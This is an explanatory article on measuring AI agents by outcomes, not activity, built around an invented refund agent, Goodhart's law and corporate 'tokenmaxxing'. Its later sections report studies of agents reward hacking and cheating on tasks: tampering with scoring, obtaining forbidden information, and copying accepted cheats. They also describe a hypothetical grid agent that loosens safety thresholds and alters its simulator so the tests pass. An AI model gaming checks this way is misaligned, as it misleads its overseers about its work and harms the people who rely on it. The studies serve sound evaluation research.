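# Measuring AI agents by outcomes rather than activity, and reporting the uncertainty that remains

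## What can be measured in an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task by taking many actions with little human input. Businesses use agents to write software, search the web and deal with customers. An agent's operator is the person or organization that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. The operator can easily count the tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and writes, the calls it makes to other software, the code changes it submits and the messages it sends to say a task is finished. These counts don't establish that the operator got the result it wanted. Checking the result is harder than counting activity, and it rarely gives a certain answer.

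### One refund, from request to result

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund the $40 they paid for a broken lamp. The shop's agent receives the message and the shop's refund policy. A language model only produces text, so the agent also needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. The model writes an instruction to look up the order, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This loop repeats as the model writes instructions to verify the customer's identity, issue the refund and send a confirmation. It continues until the model ends it or hits a limit on steps, time or money. One attempt by an agent at one task is called a run.

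A log is the record of an agent's run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs (the task, the constraints and the available tools), execution (each step of the model's reasoning, each tool call and its result) and outputs (the agent's final submission and its grading). A grader is any test, program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded.

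A single run can have several graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, sketches a test for almost exactly this task. One program checks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks the log for an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The test limits the conversation to ten turns and also tracks tool calls and tokens, without setting a pass mark for them.

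The same guide distinguishes what an agent says it did from the state it leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may end its run by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Four levels

An operator could measure the lamp refund at four levels.

| Level | What it covers | In the lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
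| Activity | What the agent did or consumed | Fourteen tool calls and some thousands of tokens |
| Output | What the agent delivered, whether or not it works | A refund order to the payment system and an email to the customer |
| Outcome | The change in the world that the operator wanted | The right customer has the right amount back |
| Difference | The outcome compared with what would have happened without the agent | The money arrives on Monday, where a clerk would have sent it on Thursday |

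A database entry marked "processed" is hard to classify. In a test with a simulated shop, there is no money and no customer, so the entry is as close to an outcome as anyone can get. In a real shop, the payment may still bounce, so the entry is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome because it is easier or faster to observe.

Calling a metric "outcome-based" does not move it up a level. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the software company Writer, propose eleven metrics under that label. Some deserve it, such as the share of tasks in which the agent achieved the goal its owner set. Others are the elapsed time per task and the tokens and tool calls spent per completed task. Those are worth knowing, but they measure speed and consumption. (The white paper's comparison of agents uses simulated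 data, so it is no evidence about how real agents perform.)

### Where the distinction comes from

Evaluators of public programmes distinguished activities, outputs and outcomes long before AI agents existed. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), guidance for charities and development projects, uses the example of a well. Digging is an activity and the finished well is usually an output, and INTRAC finds confusion between the two "surprisingly common". Villagers drinking cleaner water would be an outcome. In *Understanding Performance Measures*, the US government's juvenile justice office (OJJDP) asks the organisations it funds to report both outputs, such as staff hired and people served, and outcomes, such as changes in school performance or reoffending.

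A 1993 law required American federal agencies to write performance plans. The later text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011), defines an output measure as a recording of "activity or effort" and an outcome measure as an assessment of results against the programme's intended purpose. That wording treats activity and output as the same thing. For agents it is useful to separate them, because fourteen tool calls are the same amount of activity whether they end in a refund order or in nothing.

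This literature also covers the fourth level. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes a chain from activities to outputs, outcomes and then impacts, with assumptions at every link. It also defines the counterfactual as the situation that would exist without any intervention. In a 1969 essay reprinted in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Readings in Evaluation Research*, the sociologist Edward Suchman argued that an evaluator who sees that a programme ran and that the desired result followed must still test whether the programme caused it.

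Suchman's example of an obesity clinic shows two ways such a chain can break. The clinic is meant to get patients to lose weight, and the weight loss is meant to reduce heart disease. If patients attend but don't lose weight, the programme has failed. If they lose weight but have just as many heart attacks, the programme did what it set out to do, but the theory behind it was wrong. Similarly, a refund agent can get the refunds wrong, or it can pay every one correctly without helping the shop keep its customers.

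Medicine has a similar scheme. Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) sorts the ways of judging care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what the doctors did and whether it matched what is known to be good care. Outcome is the patient's recovery, restored function or survival. For an agent, structure would be the model, its tools and its permissions, and process would be the contents of the log.

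Donabedian listed many limits of outcomes as a measure of care, but concluded that they remain its "ultimate validators". One limit is that somebody has to choose the outcome, and can choose badly. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip in a set position, but this could be crippling for Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. Donabedian also doubted that means and ends can be cleanly separated, because most ends are means to something further. An operator therefore has to decide which end in that chain to treat as the outcome before anyone can measure it. The refund agent's outcome, "the right customer has the right amount back", is one such choice, and a shop might reasonably have made a different one.

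### Why measurement drifts downwards

Operators often report activity even when they want outcomes, partly because outcomes can take years to appear. The US Economic Development Administration funds projects to create jobs in struggling areas, and according to the White House's *Performance Measure Examples*, it measures those jobs at intervals of three, six and nine years. Donabedian acknowledged that some medical outcomes take decades to appear. A manager deciding this month whether to give an agent more work cannot wait that long.

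Outcomes can also cost more to measure than activity. Anthropic describes human graders as the gold standard but also as slow and expensive, while tool calls can be counted from the log for free. Francis Caro, who edited the Russell Sage volume, noticed that rising costs in social programmes are much more conspicuous than improving services. The imbalance is sharper for agents, because the bill itemises every token but doesn't show which customers were satisfied.

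Outcomes are also hard to attribute. The OECD glossary describes outputs as within the control of the team that produces them, but outcomes may not be. The jobs agency cuts the job numbers its grantees supply by 25 percent, because a study found its money responsible for 75 percent of the jobs in the projects it funded. That is better than claiming every job, but one fixed fraction cannot be right for every project in every economy. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS* observes that the counterfactual is harder to determine for higher-level outcomes, because outside factors have more influence on them. For example, it is fairly easy to trace a payment to the agent that ordered it, but whether the customer shops there again next year also depends on prices, competitors and the quality of the next lamp.

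The lower levels are sometimes the right ones to measure. Donabedian pointed out that outcomes can show whether care is good or bad in the aggregate without showing where the fault lies, and that examining the process may be better for judging whether people are practising properly. If an agent skips the identity check and happens to refund the right person, the outcome is good, but no shop should tolerate the method, and only the log would show that the check was skipped. Activity counts help to explain costs and locate faults, but they are misleading as measures of success, especially once somebody rewards them, which is the subject of Goodhart's law.

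### A month of refunds

In an invented example that later sections return to, an agent handles 1,000 refund requests in one month and makes 14,000 tool calls. It reports that it resolved 940 of the requests. An automatic check then looks up every request in the shop's database and passes it if the ticket is closed and a refund has the status "processed". The check passes 860 requests.

The 14,000 calls, an average of 14 per request, are an activity metric. The average helps forecast the bill, and if it doubled next month, somebody should read a few logs. But it doesn't show how many customers have their money. An agent can make a lot of calls because it verifies everything carefully or because it is stuck looking up the same order again and again.

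The figure of 940 is the number of requests the agent reported as resolved. A manager who read only those reports would believe that all 940 were resolved, but nobody has yet checked the reports against other evidence.

The shop's count of 860 is closer to a measure of outcomes because it is based on the state of the database, not the agent's description of it. But the check doesn't compare the refund with the price of the goods or test whether the policy entitled the customer to a refund. A $400 refund on a $40 lamp would be a false pass, a bad result that the grader accepts. The check can also produce a false failure, a good result that the grader rejects. If the policy rules out a refund and the agent rightly declines, the check fails the agent because the database contains no refund. The number of requests the agent handled correctly could therefore be higher or lower than 860.

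Comparing the two totals shows that between 80 and 140 of the agent's "resolved" reports conflict with the check. The number is 80 if the agent reported all 860 passing requests as resolved, and 140 if it reported every failing request as resolved. Somebody would have to open the cases to find out whether the report or the check is wrong in each one.

None of these numbers measures the fourth level. Even if the 860 were exactly right, the agent would have made matters worse if the shop's clerks could be expected to settle 900 of the same requests correctly, and it would have helped a good deal if they could be expected to settle 700. The shop cannot learn the clerks' figure from the agent's logs.

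### What remains unknown

Residual uncertainty is what the operator still does not know about the outcome after all its checks. Its five main sources are chance, grader error, untested conditions, delayed effects and unnoticed harm.

Chance is the most familiar source of uncertainty, but people still underrate it. Deming's *The Logic of Evaluation* (1975) discusses a fall in serious accidents from 74 to 63 in the month after an official took action, which the official credited to the policemen. Deming treats each month's total as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of independent events. The square root of such a count has a variance of about 1/4, so the difference between two of them has a variance of about 1/2. The square roots of 74 and 63 differ by 0.67, a little under one standard deviation (0.71). Even if the underlying danger stayed the same, two months would differ by at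 least that much about one time in three. An agent's results also vary by chance, since it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the refund agent's passes fall from 860 to 850 next month, chance could easily explain the drop.

More data reduces random error but doesn't correct a grader that keeps making the same mistake. Donabedian recounts a hospital whose pathologist reported hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of tissue, in 60 to 65 percent of uterine curettages. The true figure was between 5 and 8 percent, and having the same pathologist examine another thousand samples would only have made the wrong figure look more certain. Graders of agents also err in the other direction, by missing successes. Anthropic reports that a booking test marked its model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing when the model found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than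 the test's designers had foreseen.

The month's requests may also have left out cases the agent could meet later, such as foreign currencies, a change of policy or someone who has worked out how to talk it into a refund. More generally, Kirgis and colleagues point out that even an accurate score may not predict performance in deployment, where the context, the length of the work and the available help all differ. Timing is a separate problem, because a check at the end of the month cannot detect a payment that the bank reverses three weeks later.

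Unnoticed harm is the hardest to bound, because a check covers only what its designer thought to look for. Suchman wanted evaluations to measure unanticipated negative consequences, but this is hard to do. Kirgis and colleagues list cases from agent evaluations in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. The shop's check would pass such a refund. It would also pass a run in which the agent paid the right sum to the right person but emailed them someone else's address.

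## Why activity counts and other proxies fail when they are rewarded

In the spring of 2026, employees at several large technology companies competed to use the most AI tokens, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The token count lost most of its value as a measure once people had a reason to raise it. The theory that explains this also applies to AI agents.

### Tokenmaxxing

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard that tracked token use across Meta's workforce of more than 85,000. The board listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, and some left agents working for hours to raise their totals. Munis puts the top user's consumption at 281 billion tokens, which could have cost more than $1.4 million. Developers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer's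 *The Pulse* that people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work, as anyone who looked up their prompts could see. One developer also linked some outages to careless AI-written code.

Amazon had a similar leaderboard, KiroRank. In May the Financial Times reported that employees were running agents on trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers were watching the numbers anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Reporters found similar behaviour at Microsoft, and OpenAI also has a leaderboard.

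The companies soon changed course. Meta's leaderboard went offline two days after the press found out about it, though Meta says the employee who made it took it down unprompted. Amazon shut KiroRank on May 29. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president there, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026). Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped each employee at $1,500 of tokens a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Meta and AT&T have also imposed caps (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). By late July, an Associated Press story reported that tokenmaxxing was fading, with costs rising and no similar rise in productivity (ABC News, 2026, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*).

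Much of this comes from insiders talking to reporters, and none of these reports measures what share of the tokens went on useless work. But a strikingly weak incentive was enough to encourage such work: employees saw a public ranking and suspected that the boss might be looking at it. Amazon says that KiroRank was an unofficial trial version that only some employees used, and there is no sign that anyone received a bonus for their ranking.

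### What activity counts are good for

*'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon still measures token use to understand cost and efficiency, but discourages using it to measure developers' productivity.

Token counts are most clearly useful for cost control, because they help a finance department see rising bills coming. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told the Associated Press that token costs at the large businesses it advises have been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers spending $200 per developer per month, or $4 million a month in total. If that doubled every two months, it would reach $32 million a month after half a year.

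Counts also help to find faults. A very high count may mean the agent is stuck in a loop, and a very low count may mean it skipped something. The invented shop's agent averages 14 tool calls per refund request, so a run with only two is suspicious. An unusual count doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but a manager can use it to decide which logs to open.

Capacity planning works the same way. If the shop expects 300 requests an hour after Christmas, it needs systems that can handle about 4,200 calls an hour.

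In all these uses, nobody gains by raising the count. An engineer who wants to know why a run took 200 calls has no reason to make it 300. Problems start when the same count helps decide who gets promoted, which agent the company buys or which behaviour training reinforces.

### Accepted work per million tokens

One repair is to divide results by activity, for example by counting pieces of accepted work per million tokens. The most blatant tokenmaxxing lowers this ratio, because useless jobs add tokens without adding accepted work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, seems to have a similar idea. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes a plan to reserve heavy token use for the engineers who use tokens best.

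The ratio of accepted results to tokens depends on who decides what counts as "accepted". Suppose the shop's agent used 50 million tokens on its 1,000 refund requests. The agent reported 940 of them as resolved, which gives 18.8 per million tokens. The automatic database check passed 860, which gives 17.2. If an employee opened every case and approved 800, the ratio would be 16. All three figures cover the same month of work, and the highest relies on the agent's judgment of its own work.

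The ratio can also improve while the work gets worse. If the agent stopped verifying customers' identities, it might use a tenth fewer tokens. The database check doesn't cover identity verification, so 860 requests would still pass, and the ratio would rise from 17.2 to 19.1. In software, a developer can raise the ratio by splitting one change into five, or by asking a lenient colleague to review the changes. A stricter definition might count only code still in use three months later, but the manager would have to wait that long for the result.

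The denominator also leaves out the cost of deciding what to accept. At $5 per million tokens, the shop's 50 million tokens cost $250. An employee who spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 cases would need 83 hours, which would cost far more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this imbalance. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and barely falls. Companies then have a growing incentive to deploy work that nobody has checked, including work that "satisfies measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent". This argument is theoretical and does not measure any actual economy.

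### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and doesn't explain why this happens. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their remedies differ, so an operator needs to know which one is causing the failure.

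Regressional Goodhart arises whenever somebody picks the best performer on an imperfect score, even when everyone acts in good faith. The winner's lead is part skill and part luck, and choosing the top score selects for both. Agent benchmarks involve plenty of luck. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon researchers found network bandwidth, time limits and server reliability can move an agent's score by 5 to 10 percentage points, regardless of the underlying model's ability. If an operator tries many agents and buys the top scorer, favourable server settings probably raised that agent's score.

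A little algebra shows how much of the lead to believe. Let U be the true value of an agent's work and M its measured score, with

M = U + N,

where N is noise that is independent of U. Suppose that both are normal, that U has mean μ and variance σ²_U, and that N has mean zero and variance σ²_N. The operator sees M and wants E[U | M], the expected true value given the score.

The trick is to find a number b such that U − bM has no correlation with M. The covariance of the two is σ²_U − b(σ²_U + σ²_N), which equals zero when

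b = σ²_U / (σ²_U + σ²_N).

Because U and M are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence. Learning M therefore doesn't change the expected value of U − bM, which stays at μ − bμ. Adding bM back gives the result:

E[U | M] = μ + b(M − μ).

If the true value and the noise have equal variances, b is one half, so a score 2 above the mean predicts a true value only 1 above it. When skill and luck vary equally, the best guess is that each accounts for half of the difference.

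The gap between the top-scoring agent's score and its true value grows as the operator compares more agents. If skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer of ten agents will on average score about 2.2 above the mean and have a true value about 1.1 above it. For the top scorer of a hundred, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. The larger search finds a better agent on average, but the gap also grows, from about 1.1 to about 1.8.

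In this simple case the top scorer is still the best choice, and the operator's only mistake would be to take its score at face value. More testing reduces the noise and brings b closer to 1. But the top scorer may no longer be the best choice when some agents' scores are noisier than others'. An agent can easily get a perfect score by luck on 5 tasks but not on 500, so ranking agents by raw score favours those the operator has tested least.

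The algebra also depends on the noise being normal, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Heavy-tailed noise produces them much more often. Grading errors can easily be heavy-tailed, since most are small but an occasional bug gives full marks to nonsense. For a rough illustration, suppose the noise usually has the same spread as the true value, but one time in a hundred it comes from a distribution ten times as wide. A score of 2 above the mean still predicts a true value of about 1, and a score of 4 predicts about 1.9. A score of 6 predicts only about 0.3, because a grading fault is then a much more likely explanation than brilliant work. If the noise has a truly heavy tail and the true value doesn't, the prediction falls back to the average as the score rises, so the operator should be most suspicious of the highest scores.

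Extremal Goodhart is the risk that a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A manager might correctly notice that engineers who use a moderate number of tokens get more done than those who use none. But Meta's top user went through 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 108,000 every second. Nobody can read that fast, and the manager can't judge whether the work was any good from what ordinary users showed. Similarly, an agent that writes 20 tests for its code may well produce better code than one that writes two, but this doesn't imply that one that writes 20,000 does better still. More data from ordinary runs won't help, because the relationship may fail in runs that look nothing like them.

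Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the outcome are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the outcome. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Even if that is accurate, the reason may be that excellent engineers have more good ideas to hand over to agents, in which case a mediocre engineer who spends as much will cost more but remain mediocre. In a simpler case, the refund agent sends the confirmation email after it issues the refund, so runs with an email usually end with the customer getting the money. If the shop starts rewarding emails, the agent will send more of them and tell customers that money is on its way when it isn't. To detect this, the operator has to change the proxy deliberately in some cases and see whether the outcome changes too.

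Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with their own goals who knows what the operator is measuring. The Amazon employees who gave agents pointless work are one example. Another is a vendor that tunes its scaffold to the benchmark its customers read, and Lichtenberg notes that the big model providers publish scores from scaffolds optimized for their own models. The shop's customers can also be adversaries. If they learn that the shop judges its refund agent by their satisfaction ratings, some will threaten a bad rating unless they get money they aren't owed. This variant is hard to handle because the adversary adapts, so a statistical correction that worked last month may fail once people know about it.

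One incentive can cause several of these failures at once. A token leaderboard attracts people who want to game it, pushes their usage far outside the normal range, and relies on a doubtful causal link between token use and results.

### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists have studied a related problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. When the employer rewards the measured duties, the worker puts more effort into them, as intended, but less into the others.

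One of their examples is a contractor who works on somebody's house. The owner can easily tell whether the job finished on time, but not how much attention the contractor paid to detail. If the contractor cares only about the total hours worked, and not how they divide between speed and care, then on a fixed wage the contractor is willing to split them however the owner asks. A bonus for speed, even a small one, moves all the hours to speed, because hours spent on care earn nothing extra. If a house finished without care is worthless to the owner, the best bonus is zero. This holds even though the owner can measure speed accurately and the contractor has no fear of risk, because the owner still can't measure care.

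The model needs some adapting for AI agents, which don't get tired or prefer easy work. But agents do have limited steps, tokens and time, and a step used for one thing can't be used for another. If a company trains or selects coding agents by whether their code passes tests, it should expect agents that are good at passing tests, but it has no particular reason to expect them to write readable code or warn that the customer asked for the wrong feature.

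Rewarding measured duties draws effort away from unmeasured ones only when the two compete. If they support each other, rewarding one helps both. A shop that rewards its agent for avoiding fraudulent refunds will probably get better identity checks too, because checking identity helps prevent fraud. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest that employers separate duties by how easy they are to measure, so that a reward for one can't pull effort from another. The shop might reward one agent for processing refunds quickly and have another, with no speed target, verify identities.

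### Reward hacking

Holmström and Milgrom's contractor neglects part of the job but does the measured part honestly. An agent can also raise the measure without doing even that part, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Their definition compares a proxy reward with a true reward across a set of policies, which are complete rules for how an agent behaves. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an operator can move to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward without lowering the expected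 true reward.

The shop's database check fails this test, because it rewards refunds that the policy forbids. Suppose that the policy rules out a refund in 100 of the 1,000 requests. An agent that handles every case perfectly will decline those 100 and score 900. An agent that ignores the policy and refunds everybody will score 1,000, although it handles only 900 cases correctly. The perfect agent loses by 100 points. (Graders can be wrong in many other ways, but this flaw is enough.)

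Skalse and colleagues found that unhackable proxies are very rare. If the agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between policies. A proxy that leaves out a few details of the true reward is usually hackable. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies. For example, if the shop's software blocked refunds that the shop's rules forbid, the agent could no longer choose a policy of refunding everybody.

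This definition covers what is possible, but a hackable proxy does no harm if no agent hacks it, so we also need to know whether agents hack proxies in practice. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the percentage of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. The cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected.

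| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover only 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, so the intervals around the rates are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A gap of a few points is too small to justify choosing one model over another, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. The rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a given company, where the opportunities and incentives to do so may differ. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for its public tests itself.

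Training probably explains this behaviour, since nobody offered these agents a bonus or a place on a leaderboard. Developers use reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including shortcuts that fool the grader. The low rates at the top of the table are the most encouraging part of the result because they show that this isn't inevitable.

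Other evaluators have found cheating. Britain's AI safety institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The US standards agency NIST looked for cheating in the logs of past evaluations and found agents that had solved tasks by obtaining information they weren't meant to have. It warned that its figures cover only what its tool detected. Most studies have a similar problem, because they rely on people or language models to recognize cheating, and both can miss it. Efroni avoids this by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so software can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

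*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the token leaderboards. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

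The habit also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Because the experiments varied what the agents saw, they show that exposure caused the difference. The reports about Meta and Amazon can't show this for employees. One successful cheat in a shared workspace can therefore distort the measure for a whole team of agents.

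### When a proxy stays useful

Operators need proxies, as medical researchers do. Researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of waiting to learn how long patients live or how well they feel.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of a treatment that improved a proxy but worsened the outcome. Heart attack survivors who develop irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the irregular beats, and doctors prescribed them in the reasonable belief that this would save lives. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed, and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the death rate was more than twice as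 high on the drugs.

This is a serious case of causal Goodhart. The irregular beats did predict death, and observing more untreated patients would not have revealed the problem. Researchers had to run an experiment that changed the surrogate and then counted deaths.

Other surrogates have proved reliable. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a hypertension drug works, because trials of several kinds of drug have repeatedly found that lowering it prevents strokes. A new drug might still lower blood pressure but damage the heart in some other way.

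The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in 1989. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the true outcome. Few surrogates meet this standard, but an operator can run a test based on it. Suppose the shop checks a random sample of the refunds that passed its database check and finds that 95 percent were correct. It then starts selecting agents by their pass rate. A few months later it checks another sample, and only 80 percent are correct. A pass is now weaker evidence that a refund was correct, so the shop should stop treating a rising pass rate as good news. The shop has to look at real outcomes to discover this, but only for a sample of refunds.

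The harm from rewarding a proxy depends on how hard someone optimizes it as well as how good it is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that pursues a proxy for what its designer wants. They prove that if the agent is capable enough, a safe proxy must contain an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. The designer must identify safe outcomes, which are rare, and provide many alternatives, because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular one. For a coding agent, they suggest this could mean specifying millions or billions of terabytes. Random behaviour does much less damage than a capable agent pursuing a flawed proxy, because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

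The paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The theorem makes strong assumptions. Its basic form assumes that when the agent learns that one outcome is good, it learns nothing about similar outcomes. An extended version lets the agent generalize within groups of outcomes, but not between them.

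The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". It starts from an agent's default behaviour and lets the agent move away from it in pursuit of the proxy, at a price. The agent maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from default behaviour),

where λ is the optimization pressure and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to its default. As λ grows, the agent chases the proxy harder. The theorem says that however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than its default, provided that the possible default policies sometimes differ in value.

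An invented example shows why. Suppose a refund agent has 10,000 ways of working, all initially equally likely. Of these, 5,000 are careless and have a score of 0 and a true value of 0. Another 4,999 are careful and have a score of 1 and a true value of 1. The last one exploits the check and has a score of 3 and a true value of −20. Under the formula, the chance of each way of working is proportional to e^(λ × score).

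| Pressure (λ) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.10 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 2.63 | −16.1 |

Under gentle pressure, the agent mostly shifts from careless to careful work, and the true value rises. Under strong pressure, it shifts to the exploit, which is so rare at first that a tester would probably never see it. At λ = 5, the agent uses the exploit about 81 percent of the time.

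The theorem guarantees that a good level of pressure exists for some proxy, but it doesn't guarantee one for the proxy an operator has, or provide a way to find it. This kind of restraint also gives little protection when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that an agent can then stay close to its default, earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and still be no more useful than before. A few enormous errors are enough, because the agent only has to reach them occasionally.

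Marklund and colleagues warn about what happens when a capable agent maximizes a fixed objective that judges it by outcomes. An operator can still measure outcomes to decide whether an agent is doing its job, without having the agent maximize that measurement. It helps to keep some checks out of the reward. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data.

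In the refund example, the score rises at every step, including those where the agent does serious damage. A shop that watched only the score would keep increasing the pressure. It would have to check some of the cases to see who got paid before it could notice that the true value had peaked somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 2.

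## How outcomes are checked, and how the checks err

A shop that reviews some of its refund cases still has to decide which ones the agent got right. Developers mostly check outcomes in four ways: comparing the resulting database with a correct one, running hidden tests, having a language model grade the work with a scoring guide, or asking a human expert. All four methods produce false passes and false failures, in some cases often enough to change what an operator should conclude about an agent.

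### Comparing the final database with the correct one

τ-bench is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. Each task has a database of records and a simulated customer who wants something. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools that can change the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with a correct version that the task's designer prepared. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, explain that the program hashes the database, which means reducing it to a short string of characters that changes if any record changes. The run passes if the two strings match and fails if they don't, with no partial credit.

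This check is much better than the invented shop's, which accepts any refund marked "processed". For the broken lamp, the correct database contains one refund of $40 on one order. A $400 refund, a second refund or a refund to somebody else would each change the string, and the run would fail.

False passes remain because the comparison covers only the final records. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which checks of this kind passed τ-bench runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing. An agent that skips the identity check can leave the same records as one that performs it. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing will pass. If the shop's policy rules out a refund in 100 of the 1,000 requests, an agent that never responded would score 10 percent.

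False failures arise when a task has more than one good outcome. The agent might pay the $40 as two $20 refunds, or the customer might be happy with a replacement lamp, but neither result would match the prepared database. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a booking test this way when it used the airline loophole to reach a good outcome the designers hadn't foreseen. False failures also arise when the designer prepares the wrong database, because every correct run then fails.

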